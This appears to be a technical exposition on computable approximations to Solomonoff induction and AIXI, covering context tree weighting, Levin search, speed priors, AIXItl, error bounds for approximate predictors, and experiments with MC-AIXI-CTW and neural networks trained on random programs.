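Some model classes have enough structure that an agent can average over all their members without examining each one. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) presents a data compression method, context tree weighting, that does this for models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that approximates AIXI, uses this method to predict its percepts.

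A model in this class is a tree that specifies how many of the most recent bits to use when predicting the next one. It might use only the last bit if that was 1, but the last two bits if it was 0. Each leaf of the tree stands for one such string of recent bits, called a context, and has its own probability that the next bit is 1. No context may be longer than a fixed depth D.

At depth 1 there are only two trees. One has no memory and uses the same probability at every step. The other uses the previous bit, with one probability after a 0 and another after a 1. The method gives each tree a weight of one half. It does not know the probabilities, so in each context it estimates them from the number of zeros, a, and ones, b, that have followed that context so far:

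probability that the next bit is 1 = (b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. An appendix to *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for percepts with more than two possible values. That formula also starts every count at one half.

Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and the bit before it was 1. The tree with no memory assigns the four bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/8, whose product is 3/128. The other tree treats bits that follow a 1 separately from bits that follow a 0. After a 1, the next bit was 0 both times, which has probability 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8. After a 0, the next bit was 1 both times, which also has probability 3/8. The product is 9/64, six times as high as for the tree with no memory.

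| Bits so far | No memory | Previous bit | Average | Share of the weight on "previous bit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3/128 | 9/64 | 21/256 | 6/7 |

For the fifth bit, the tree with no memory gives 0 a probability of 1/2, and the other tree gives it 5/6. The weighted average is 1/7 · 1/2 + 6/7 · 5/6 = 11/14, or about 0.79. The method moves weight towards the tree that predicts better, but never rejects either one.

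For greater depths, the method stores counts for every context of up to D bits and combines them from the longest contexts to the shortest. If P(s) is the estimator's probability for the bits that followed context s, the combined probability W(s) is

W(s) = ½ · P(s) + ½ · W(0s) · W(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that look one bit further back. At depth D there is nothing further to combine, so W(s) = P(s). The first half of the formula stands for all trees that stop at s and the second for all trees that continue. For the empty context, W is therefore the weighted average over every tree in the class, and simpler trees generally have more weight.

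At depth D, each new bit changes the counts only for the D + 1 contexts that match the most recent bits. At depth 10, the method therefore averages over about 10¹⁸¹ trees by updating 11 contexts per bit. Its total running time is proportional to the length of the sequence.

### When the truth lies outside the class

Willems and colleagues compare their method with every model in the class and do not assume that any of them generated the data. They measure a predictor's loss in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the whole sequence. For a tree with k leaves that takes c bits to describe, and any choice of probabilities at the leaves, the method's loss on T bits exceeds that model's loss by at most

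c + k · (½ log₂(T/k) + 1),

as long as T is at least k. On an alternating sequence of 1,000 bits, the best depth-1 model has no loss at all, and the bound for the method is about 12 bits. A fair coin would lose 1,000.

This guarantee is only as good as the best model in the class. Suppose the sequence repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. The last two bits are enough to predict the next one perfectly, but the last bit alone is followed by 0 and 1 equally often. At depth 1, the method's predicted probabilities therefore approach one half, and more data does not improve them.

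An environment that runs the predictor and always returns the less likely bit makes the predictor lose at least one bit per step. By the same bound, every depth-1 model must lose at least 988 bits on the first 1,000 steps. The environment can therefore cause this loss only with a sequence that no model in the class predicts much better than a coin flip. The environment is also a short program that runs almost as fast as the predictor, so environments outside a class can be simple and fast.

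An agent that eliminates models has no comparable protection. If a finite class of deterministic models doesn't include the true environment, the history may eventually contradict every model in it. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent then has no model left to act on, although their version for random environments always keeps at least the most likely model.

A model that predicts almost as well as possible may still lead to poor actions, because a bound on prediction loss covers only the percepts the agent received, not what would have happened if it had acted differently. A two-button machine where three right presses in a row unlock a reward of 1 has only four states, but no context tree of fixed depth represents it exactly. If the agent unlocks the reward and then presses left for longer than the tree's memory, the recent record looks the same as if the reward were still locked.

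Likelihood also gives rewards no more weight than other observations. Suppose each percept contains a reward of 0 or 1 and the state of two flickering lights. One model predicts the reward perfectly and treats the lights as coin tosses. The other treats the reward as a coin toss but gives each light's actual state a probability of 0.9. Compared with a model that treats everything as coin tosses, the first model's loss is one bit lower per step and the second's is about 1.7 bits lower. An agent that weights models by likelihood will come to rely on the second, which is useless for choosing actions.

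## Checking under a time limit

The model classes in the previous section guarantee that every check ends, but only by excluding some programs. An agent can instead keep all programs as candidates and divide its limited computing time among them. It then never has to decide which programs will produce an output, but it must act while some are still running, and one of those may be the true environment.

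### Dovetailing

An agent can't run an endless list of programs one after another, because the first silent program would hold up all the rest. It also can't give every program one step in turn, because the first round would never end. *Dovetailing* avoids both problems by interleaving the programs so that each gets a fixed share of the steps. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a schedule by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi that runs the programs in the order

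1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5 …

Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on, so program k gets one step in 2ᵏ. Eventually, every program that produces an answer gets enough steps to finish. But if program 40 needs a million steps, it finishes only after about 10¹⁸ steps in total.

### Levin search

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) dates Leonid Levin's search algorithm to 1973. The algorithm assigns the shares of computing time by program length instead of by position on a list. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l). If no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most one.

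The algorithm solves problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding two factors of a given number. It runs all programs at once, checks whatever they output, and stops at the first correct solution. Suppose a program of l bits finds a solution in t steps, including the check. After T steps in total, that program has had 2^(−l) · T of them, so it finishes when

2^(−l) · T = t, which gives T = 2^l · t.

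For a program that needs a million steps, the bound is as follows.

| Program length l | Factor 2^l | Total steps | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | about 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.1·10¹⁸ | 35 years |

On large problems, Levin search is at most a constant factor slower than the best program, even though the user does not know which program that is. The factor depends on the program but not on the size of the problem.

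A computer can run the search in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits from the beginning for 2^(i−l) steps. A program finishes in the first phase i for which

l + log₂ t ≤ i,

so an extra bit of length delays a program as much as a doubling of its running time. Each phase takes at most 2^i steps, and restarting the programs in each phase raises the total to at most four times the bound above.

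An agent can use the same search to find a model that reproduces its history, because checking a model's output only requires comparing it with the recorded percepts. Among the five candidate programs for the history of three echoes, if Echo has 20 bits and needs 30 steps, it finishes in phase 25, and if Slow Echo has 40 bits and needs three billion steps, it would finish in phase 72. Goldbach and Loop may never finish, but they can delay the other programs only by their own shares of the time.

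The search is harder to apply to actions than to models. An agent can quickly check whether a model fits the history, but it has no comparably quick way to check that an action is the best one. Hutter gives reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, as an example of a problem that does not have the form Levin search requires.

### Rejecting a slow model that is true

The typical error under a time limit is to reject the true model because it is slow. In the echo example, this error is harmless as long as Echo is also a candidate, because Echo and Slow Echo return the same percepts. If Echo is not a candidate, Slow Echo is the only remaining program known to fit. An agent that allows each candidate a million steps then rejects Slow Echo and has no model left to act on. Later percepts cannot correct this, because the agent never runs Slow Echo again.

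An agent can avoid a permanent error by setting unfinished programs aside and trying them again with more time. Suppose that before step n it allows each program 2ⁿ computing steps to reproduce the n − 1 percepts recorded so far. Slow Echo needs about a billion computing steps per percept. It runs out of time at step 34, but at step 35 it needs about 34.0 billion computing steps and is allowed 34.4 billion, so the agent readmits it. With a slower-growing limit of a million times n², the agent would readmit it at about step 1,000.

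A speed prior is a third option. It lowers a model's weight according to its running time, without excluding it altogether.

| Program | Fixed limit of a million steps | Limit of 2ⁿ before step n | Speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Kept | Kept after the first few steps | High weight |
| Zero | Dropped, contradicts the history | Dropped, contradicts the history | No weight after step 2 |
| Slow Echo | Dropped for good | Readmitted at step 35 | Low weight |
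| Goldbach | Dropped for good | Readmitted at step 67 at the earliest, if ever | No weight unless it answers |
| Loop | Dropped for good | Never readmitted | No weight |

The figure for Goldbach is based on the even numbers that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have checked, at one computing step per number. By step 67, the agent would allow each candidate about 1.5·10²⁰ computing steps, so a fast-growing limit soon becomes impractical.

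A growing limit can also exclude the true model permanently. If that model needs 3ⁿ steps to reproduce the record at step n, a limit of 2ⁿ falls further behind at every step, so the agent never readmits the model. A limit that grows fast enough would admit this model, but for any computable limit, there are computable environments whose time requirements grow faster.

### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed how well it predicts and how long it takes to compute, and proposed a variant. Their variant divides each program's weight in the Solomonoff prior by its running time:

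S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior has the same form with 2^(−2|p|) in place of 2^(−|p|), so it penalises length twice as heavily.

The new prior assigns a total probability of at most 1/t to all data that take more than t steps to compute. For example, an agent that uses it assigns a probability of at most one in a million to its data taking more than a million steps to compute.

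With the lengths above, Slow Echo has about a millionth of Echo's weight under the Solomonoff prior. It also takes 100 million times as long to run, so under the new speed prior it has only about 10⁻¹⁴ of Echo's weight. If Echo is missing, Slow Echo's main rival might be a fast 20-bit model that treats every percept as a coin toss and so loses one bit per percept. Slow Echo starts about 50 bits behind, 20 for its length and 30 for its billion computation steps per percept, so it overtakes the coin model after about 50 percepts.

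This calculation also shows where a speed prior fails. If a model's total running time doubles at every step, its penalty grows by one bit per step. The coin model's loss grows at the same rate, so the slower model may never overtake the coin model. If the running time grows only like a power of n, the penalty grows like log n, and the coin model's loss soon exceeds it.

Filan and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem for sequences without actions. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the probabilities of the true source to within a constant factor. A predictor that uses the new prior then has an expected loss over n steps of at most

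L + 2D + 2√(L · D), with D = O(log n),

where L is the expected loss of a predictor that knows the source. If the source is deterministic and the loss is the number of errors, L is 0 and the predictor makes only O(log n) errors. For the Solomonoff prior, the corresponding D stays bounded.

Schmidhuber's prior has the same logarithmic bound for deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. The proof fails for random sources because a program that reproduces n coin tosses must contain about n bits, and the doubled penalty on program length adds two bits per toss instead of one. Filan and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for this prior, but they leave the question open.

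Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's. An algorithm can run the phases of the search until the uncounted programs can add only a small fraction to the total. The table gives upper bounds on the time this takes.

| Prior | For any string | Along a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber (2002) | Exponential | Polynomial |
| Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) | Doubly exponential | Exponential |

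The new prior predicts a wider range of sources but takes far longer to compute. After k phases, the programs still missing from Schmidhuber's prior have a total weight of at most 2^(−k). For the new prior, the bound is only about 2/k, because there are so many long programs that their combined weight can still matter. Ignoring smaller factors, a string of 20 bits can require about 40 phases for Schmidhuber's prior and about two million for the new one. Two million phases would take at least 10^600,000 steps.

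No polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either prior. If one could, Putnam's diagonal argument would give a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time but on which the approximation mispredicts every term. This would contradict the theorems, which allow only O(log n) errors on such a sequence.

Vladimir Vovk took another approach in 1989 and fixed a polynomial time limit in advance. His predictor runs in polynomial time but covers only sources within that limit. With a speed prior, the designer doesn't have to choose a polynomial, but the predictor can't run in polynomial time on every input.

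### AIXItl

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a time-limited agent that divides computing time among policies instead of models. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) presents an early version, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the full construction.

The more obvious design would limit each environment model to l bits and t steps, average over the models, and plan by searching every possible future. Hutter rejects it because the resulting agent would surpass only other agents that plan by exhaustive search. Surpassing them means little in chess, for example, where an exhaustive player with a reasonable time limit is very weak.

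AIXItl therefore considers every policy of at most l bits that takes at most t computation steps per action. With each action, a policy outputs a *claim*, an estimate of how much reward it will collect from then on. The true value is the policy's expected reward under AIXI's mixture ξ, which no algorithm can compute. AIXItl accepts a policy only if there is a proof that its claim does not exceed this value after any history.

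Such proofs exist because an algorithm can approach a policy's value from below. A policy can spend a fixed number of steps adding up the rewards that ξ has been shown to give it, then claim that total as its value. The claim may be far below the true value but can't exceed it.

The agent works as follows:

1. It writes down every string of a fixed length P and keeps those that are valid proofs that some policy never overrates itself.
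2. From the policies these proofs cover, it removes those longer than l bits.
3. At each step, it runs all remaining policies on the history. If a policy has not answered after t steps, the agent stops it and records a claim of 0.
4. It performs the action of the policy with the highest claim, receives a percept, and returns to line 3.

Unlike the default verdict of a consistency checker, the default in line 3 is safe. It claims a value of at least 0, which is true of every policy because rewards are never negative. A timeout may therefore cause the agent to overlook a good policy, but never to overrate a bad one.

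Each step takes on the order of 2^l · t computing steps, since there are about 2^l policies. The proof search runs once, before the first action, and takes on the order of P² · 2^P computing steps.

Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any policy within the limits that has a proof of at most P bits, in the sense that AIXItl's claim is at least as high after every history. This follows directly from line 4, but a higher claim does not guarantee a higher reward. Suppose policy A has a claim of 4 and a true value of 5, policy B has a claim of 2 and a true value of 9, and policy C has a claim of 8 and a true value of 3. AIXItl excludes C because its claim exceeds its true value, then chooses A over B because A's claim is higher, even though B has the higher true value.

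### Weaknesses of AIXItl

With l = 40 and t = 1 million, AIXItl needs about 10¹⁸ steps per action, or about 35 years at a billion steps per second. The preparation takes even longer, because a proof about a policy is usually much longer than the policy. Even with a proof-length limit of P = 1,000, preparation would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

Hutter reduced the factor 2^l to 5 for any precisely specified computation. His algorithm searches for proofs that some program computes the required function within some time bound, and spends 80% of its time running the program with the lowest bound found so far. But the guarantee also includes an additive constant, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof and exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps for a proof of 1,000 bits.

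AIXItl also misses some good policies. A policy might never overrate itself but have no proof of this, or only proofs longer than P. Another may choose excellent actions but, like policy B above, take too long to justify a high claim. Hutter doubts that a complex policy could find good actions without some process of justifying them, but concedes that this process might not translate into a provable estimate of reward.

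AIXItl can also run into problems when it switches between policies. It may follow one policy for ten steps and then switch to another with a higher claimed value, which has to continue from a position its own actions would not have led to. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

Under a time limit, an agent may be unable to use even a simple model, such as one that decrypts messages. A short program can decrypt a message by finding the prime factors of the public key, so AIXI needs very little data to learn how to decrypt. But factoring a large key takes so long that, according to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, no practical amount of preparation would let AIXItl do it.

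The limits l and t also depend on the machine. Hutter assumes that one machine can simulate another in time proportional to the original running time, which is not true of all machines. To check whether a string of a million digits reads the same in both directions, a one-tape Turing machine has to move back and forth, which takes on the order of 10¹² steps. A two-tape machine needs only a few million. A limit of a billion steps would therefore exclude this program on the one-tape machine but allow it on the two-tape machine. Program lengths also differ between machines, and each extra bit in a policy's program doubles the computation needed to include that policy. The theorem about the new speed prior is less sensitive to the choice of machine, because standard machines can simulate each other in polynomial time.

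### Guarantees within and beyond the limit

The guarantees for finite classes still hold for environments that run within a fixed time limit. For example, Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent can use clocked programs as its class. With all 2²⁰ programs of 20 bits, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their bound allows about 48 million steps on which the agent's value is more than ε below the best achievable. The bound applies only if one of the clocked programs is the true environment.

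Like any computable policy, AIXItl is not guaranteed to be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The environment in which it fails may be simple. AIXItl's program consists of a fixed procedure and the three numbers l, t and P, which take only a few dozen bits to write down in the example above. The program for an environment that runs AIXItl and rewards a different action is only slightly longer. This environment is beyond the agent's limits because its running time is slightly more than AIXItl's.

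### How close an approximation must be

An agent that stops its search early may have a model that is nearly the best. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, studied whether a nearly best model is good enough for prediction. Their learner gives each model the score

λ · (length of the model) + log₂(1 / probability of the data under the model),

and at each step it predicts with a model whose score is close to the lowest. The theorems assume that the true source is among the models, and they cover any cause of imperfect search, not only time limits.

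If the score is always within a fixed number of bits C of the lowest and λ is at least 1, the total expected squared error over all time is finite. For λ = 1, the bound is

336 · 2^C / w,

where w is the prior weight of the true source. Each extra bit of slack doubles the bound. So does each extra bit of the source's complexity, whereas the bound for the exact Solomonoff mixture grows only in proportion to that complexity.

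If λ is below 1, the total error can be infinite, because the learner may memorise the data. With λ = ½, a model that stores 1,000 coin tosses scores about 500, while the true model, a fair coin, scores about 1,000. Lower scores are better, so the learner can choose a new table of stored tosses at every step and predict the next toss with complete but unjustified certainty.

Slack proportional to the score can also lead to infinite error, whatever the value of λ. Suppose the learner accepts any score within 1% of the lowest. On fair coin tosses, the lowest score grows by about one bit per toss, so the slack grows by about 0.01 bits per toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.55 loses only about 0.007 bits per toss compared with the fair coin, so the learner may keep using it forever.

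An agent with a time limit may not stay within a fixed slack of the best score. Suppose a 100-bit program generates random-looking bits but is too slow for the agent to run. After 10,000 bits, the best score is about 100. If the agent finds no pattern it can compute within the limit, it can do no better than a coin model, which scores about 10,000. The gap grows with every new bit, so the theorem for fixed slack doesn't apply.

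Li and Teng (2026) asked the same question in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* about a predictor that approximates the whole mixture ξ. They assume that, on data drawn from ξ, the predictor's expected total loss exceeds ξ's by at most η bits. The approximation then adds at most on the order of η to the squared error, averaged over all environments by prior weight. But in a single environment of complexity K it can add on the order of η · 2^K, and they prove that this happens for infinitely many environments.

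A predictor can be very wrong in rare situations while barely raising its average loss. Suppose a history has probability 2⁻²⁰ under the mixture but is sure to occur in one deterministic environment. If the predictor assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome for 1,000 steps after that history, its expected loss under the mixture rises by at most about 0.001 bits, but in that environment it makes 1,000 uninformed predictions in a row.

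No computable predictor can keep η bounded forever for a mixture that includes every computable sequence. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) proves this by constructing a computable sequence in which the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 5/8. If that sequence has weight w in the mixture, the predictor's extra loss after H steps is at least about 0.68 · w · H − 1 bits. For w = 2⁻³⁰, this lower bound is negative until H reaches about 1.6 billion, so the proof doesn't rule out a close approximation over a long finite period.

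An agent that acts on its predictions can make a rare error common. In one of Suwandi's examples, applied here to 20 button presses, 20 left presses in a row earn a reward with probability 1/4, and every other sequence earns it with probability 1/2. The agent's model wrongly gives the reward a probability of 3/4 after 20 left presses. Random presses produce that sequence only about once in a million attempts, so the error hardly affects the model's average loss on data collected that way. But a planner that relies on the model chooses the sequence every time. Suwandi shows that the effects of a rare environment and a rare action sequence can multiply, even for computable predictors, and leaves open whether limits on running time would change the worst case.

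## Experiments with approximations to the universal mixture

The theorems about approximate predictors take the size of the approximation error as given, so experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can build a good approximation. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One replaces the class of all programs with context trees, and the other trains a neural network on the output of random programs. In both, the finished system can make predictions without waiting for a program that may never halt.

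### MC-AIXI-CTW

In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues built an agent that keeps AIXI's overall design but simplifies its model and its planner. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) presents an earlier version as the first practical agent derived from AIXI theory.

The agent uses context tree weighting instead of a mixture over all computable environments. This method averages over every tree up to a fixed depth and always returns a probability. The agent encodes each percept as a string of bits and predicts the bits one at a time. It also records its actions so the trees can use them as context, but it does not predict them.

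For planning, the agent samples possible futures instead of going through all of them, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current history, it picks an action, draws a percept from its model, and repeats this up to a fixed horizon. It does this hundreds or thousands of times and records the average total reward that follows each action. At each simulated history, it next tries the action with the highest

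average reward + C · √(log T / Tₐ),

where the average is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, T counts the visits to that history, Tₐ counts how often the agent has tried action a there, and C is a constant. Suppose C = 1 and the agent has tried left 90 times with an average of 0.6, and right 10 times with an average of 0.3. Left scores about 0.83 and right about 0.98, so the agent tries right next. Most simulations still go to promising actions, but none is ignored forever.

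If the trees can represent the true environment, the average squared error in the agent's estimates of a policy's value tends to zero, because the sum of the squared errors over b steps grows only like log b. The theorem does not cover environments that the trees cannot represent.

### Results in nine environments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine environments without giving it the rules. The table shows what the agent needed to play near-optimally in eight of them on a workstation with two four-core processors.

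| Environment | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

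In the tiger problem, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100 and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly with probability 0.85. After a single report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 · 10 − 0.15 · 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the door they indicate is safe with probability 0.97, and the expected reward for opening it is about 6.7. The agent therefore has to remember what it has heard and accept the penalty for listening again before it opens a door.

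In the extended version, the agent starts in a chair. It can hear the tiger only while seated, but must stand up before it can open a door. The agent averaged a reward of 3.97 per step. A simpler planner that used the same model but chose every simulated action after the first at random averaged −0.97. In the other environments the two planners did about equally well, and Veness and colleagues conclude that success in their tests depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

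The agent did at least as well as two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever they could be compared. It still needed a great deal of experience for such small problems, including five million steps for Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. The best possible average in Kuhn poker is 1/18 of a chip per round, so it probably takes many rounds to distinguish a good strategy from a slightly worse one.

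The ninth environment was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent sees only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in its direct line of sight. Nobody knows the optimal policy. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

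Its short memory may be one reason. Each step of Pacman adds 26 bits to the record, and the trees used about the last 96 bits, or less than four steps. More experience cannot make up for a memory that is too short. Suwandi proves that if a predictor discards part of the history, its excess loss is at least the information that the discarded part carried about later percepts. For example, if the first percept is a random bit and the second repeats it, a predictor that discards the first has an excess loss of one bit, however long it trains.

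The agent also eventually stops exploring at random. During learning, it chose a random action at step t with probability ε · γᵗ. In the one-dimensional maze, where ε = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, these probabilities sum to 90, which is the expected total number of random choices. Once its random choices end, MC-AIXI-CTW explores only if its planner predicts a benefit within the search horizon. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, by contrast, continues to explore in bursts indefinitely.

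### Learning from the output of random programs

The Solomonoff prior can't be computed, but it is easy to sample from by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine and recording what it prints. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks to predict such samples one symbol at a time.

Suppose 1,000 of the samples begin with 010, and 800 of these continue with a 1. A network minimises its average loss on that next symbol by giving 1 a probability of 0.8. As the number of samples grows, this fraction approaches the prior's prediction. A network that minimises its loss on enough samples would therefore predict as the prior does, although it never runs a program or compares one with the data.

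The halting problem arises in generating the training data, because some programs stop printing but keep running. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran each program for at most 1,000 computing steps with 200 memory cells, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. If a program had printed only 40 symbols by then, they trained the network on those 40 and assumed nothing about any later symbols. This matches Solomonoff's normalisation, which gives the probability of each possible next symbol assuming there is one, so the researchers didn't have to determine whether the program would eventually have printed more.

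The limits still affect what the network learns. A program like Slow Echo, which counts to a billion before it prints anything, contributes no data. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the samples approach the Solomonoff prior as the limits grow. The network's predictions also approach those of the prior only if the network is large enough to represent it and training finds the right settings. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

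Their programs were in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions in which every string of instructions is a valid program. Most random programs produce nothing of interest, so the researchers made some instruction sequences more likely than others, which increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that the prior stays universal after this change under mild conditions, chiefly that every program keeps a positive probability.

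The researchers compared five types of network in three sizes. The two best types were the LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, and the Transformer, which compares each symbol directly with the earlier ones. They trained separate networks on three kinds of data. Each network received 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128.

| Data | Comparison | Result |
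|---|---|---|
| Sequences from random context trees | Context tree weighting, the optimal predictor for this data | The largest Transformer and LSTM matched it or came close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string | The correct answers | The largest Transformer did best |
| Output of random programs | An upper bound on the Solomonoff predictor's loss | All the networks beat the bound |

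The context-tree result is the most informative because the optimum is known. There are about 10^3,000,000 trees of depth up to 24, and the networks learned to predict almost as well as an exact average over them. But the networks trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On test sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

The bound for program output is easier to beat. If a 40-bit program printed a sequence, the Solomonoff predictor loses at most 40 bits on it, but a much shorter program may print the same sequence. If the shortest has 12 bits, the Solomonoff predictor loses at most 12, so a network that loses 30 beats the 40-bit bound but still loses at least 18 bits more than the Solomonoff predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues removed unnecessary instructions from each program before calculating the bound, and they describe it as loose. They also point out that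 it uses the program that generated each sequence, which the networks never see.

The networks trained on program output were then tested on other data. The Transformers became slightly more accurate on the 15 algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs transferred best to context-tree sequences. This suggests that the networks had learned some generally useful patterns.

### Work since 2024

Several later papers take up the same idea. Suwandi lists Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) among the neural approaches that learn to predict from a distribution of tasks. Suwandi also mentions a 2026 paper by Aditya Cowsik and others, *Self-play pretraining with zero data*, which adapts the training tasks during learning. A 2026 review by Tim Genewein and others, including several of the 2024 researchers, connects this kind of training with data compression. According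 to Li and Teng, the review stresses that the theory has not yet been extended to networks that cannot represent the exact mixture or do not train perfectly.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner for this setting. The learner keeps a prior over possible distributions of programs, rather than assuming one universal machine, and updates that prior as more data arrives. It is as incomputable as Solomonoff's learner, and according to the paper, any approximations based on it may be just as impractical.

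### What a small training error guarantees

Li and Teng's theorems apply to any method of approximation, including trained networks. If η is again the predictor's expected excess loss over the exact mixture, in bits, its squared errors in an environment of complexity K add up to at most about

1.1 · (K + η · 2^K).

Li and Teng say that they used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked and revised.

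Suwandi's version for agents adds a factor κ for poorly explored actions:

1.4 · (K + κ · η · 2^K).

κ is the largest ratio between how often the agent's policy reaches a given history and action and how often the training policy reached them, with percepts drawn from the mixture. If the training policy pressed right throughout one episode in ten and the agent always presses right, κ is 10. Over H steps, the total error can never exceed 2H, because the squared error of a single prediction is at most 2.

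For a training error of 0.01 bits and episodes of 256 steps, the term that comes from approximation has the following size.

| Complexity K | η · 2^K | The same with κ = 10 | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.32 | 3.2 | 512 |
| 20 bits | about 10,500 | about 105,000 | 512 |

In the 5-bit environment, the approximation hardly matters unless exploration was poor. In the 20-bit environment, the bound is far above the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing. Even with κ = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible error from 16 bits upwards. If each of BrainPhoque's seven instructions counts as about 2.8 bits, a 16-bit program has fewer than six instructions.

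Suwandi shows that an agent does not always face the full factor of 2^K. At each prediction, the factor is 2^b, where b is the number of bits by which the history so far has raised the true environment's weight in the mixture. If an episode never provides more than 5 bits of evidence for a 20-bit environment, the factor is at most 32. The full factor applies when the history has almost identified a rare environment and the agent then takes an action that was rare in training. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments allow an error of this size, but a trained network will not necessarily make it.

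### Why a good average can hide a lost model

For η = 0.01, approximation adds at most 0.007 to the total squared error averaged over environments. The approximate predictor may still be useless in a particular 20-bit environment, because that environment has a weight of only about one in a million.

Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment illustrates how hard such a failure would be to notice. They evaluated their networks on 6,000 sequences. If an environment generates one sequence in 2²⁰, the chance that the test contains any of its sequences is about 0.6%, although the training data would contain about 61. If an environment generates one sequence in 2³⁰, there is a 94% chance that none of the 64 million training sequences comes from it, in which case the network can predict it well only by generalising from other programs.

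The failure would not show up in the training loss either, because errors after rare histories barely raise it. With a training error of 0.01 bits, the network could still guess at random for 256 binary symbols in each of about 40 different 20-bit environments.

An agent that eliminates models can check whether a particular program is still on its list, and an exact mixture gives each program a weight that the data can raise or lower. A trained network has neither a list of programs nor explicit weights for them, so a researcher has to test it on data from a particular model to learn whether it can still predict like that model. Good results on other data are weak evidence that it can.

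A designer can limit a model's average error on environments known in advance to matter by including them in training. If a share λ of the training sequences comes from a chosen family of environments, Li and Teng's bound on the average excess error over that family is of the order of log₂(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was in training before. For λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the two terms are about 3.3 and 0.1. Because the bound is on an average, the model can still do badly on a rare member of the family.

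The choice of programming language matters for the same reason. If program lengths on two universal machines differ by at most c bits, a predictor trained on one machine's output has an average excess error on the order of c + 4^c · η under the other machine's prior. With c = 10 and η = 0.01, the second term is again about 10,000.

### From prediction to action

A planner may rely on predictions that training never tested. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and another action yields the same reward with probability 0.9. The training policy always chose the safe action, so the model has zero training error even though it predicts that the other action yields the reward with a probability of only 0.1. The planner therefore chooses the safe action, and its expected reward is 0.4 lower than it would be with the other action.

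If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, a planner that finds the best policy under its learned model loses at most

√(2 ln 2 · κ · η)

compared with the best policy under the exact mixture. Here κ must cover both policies. For η = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.12 with κ = 1 and 0.37 with κ = 10. Above κ = 72, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Even a small loss here is an average over environments, and the agent may lose much more in the true one.

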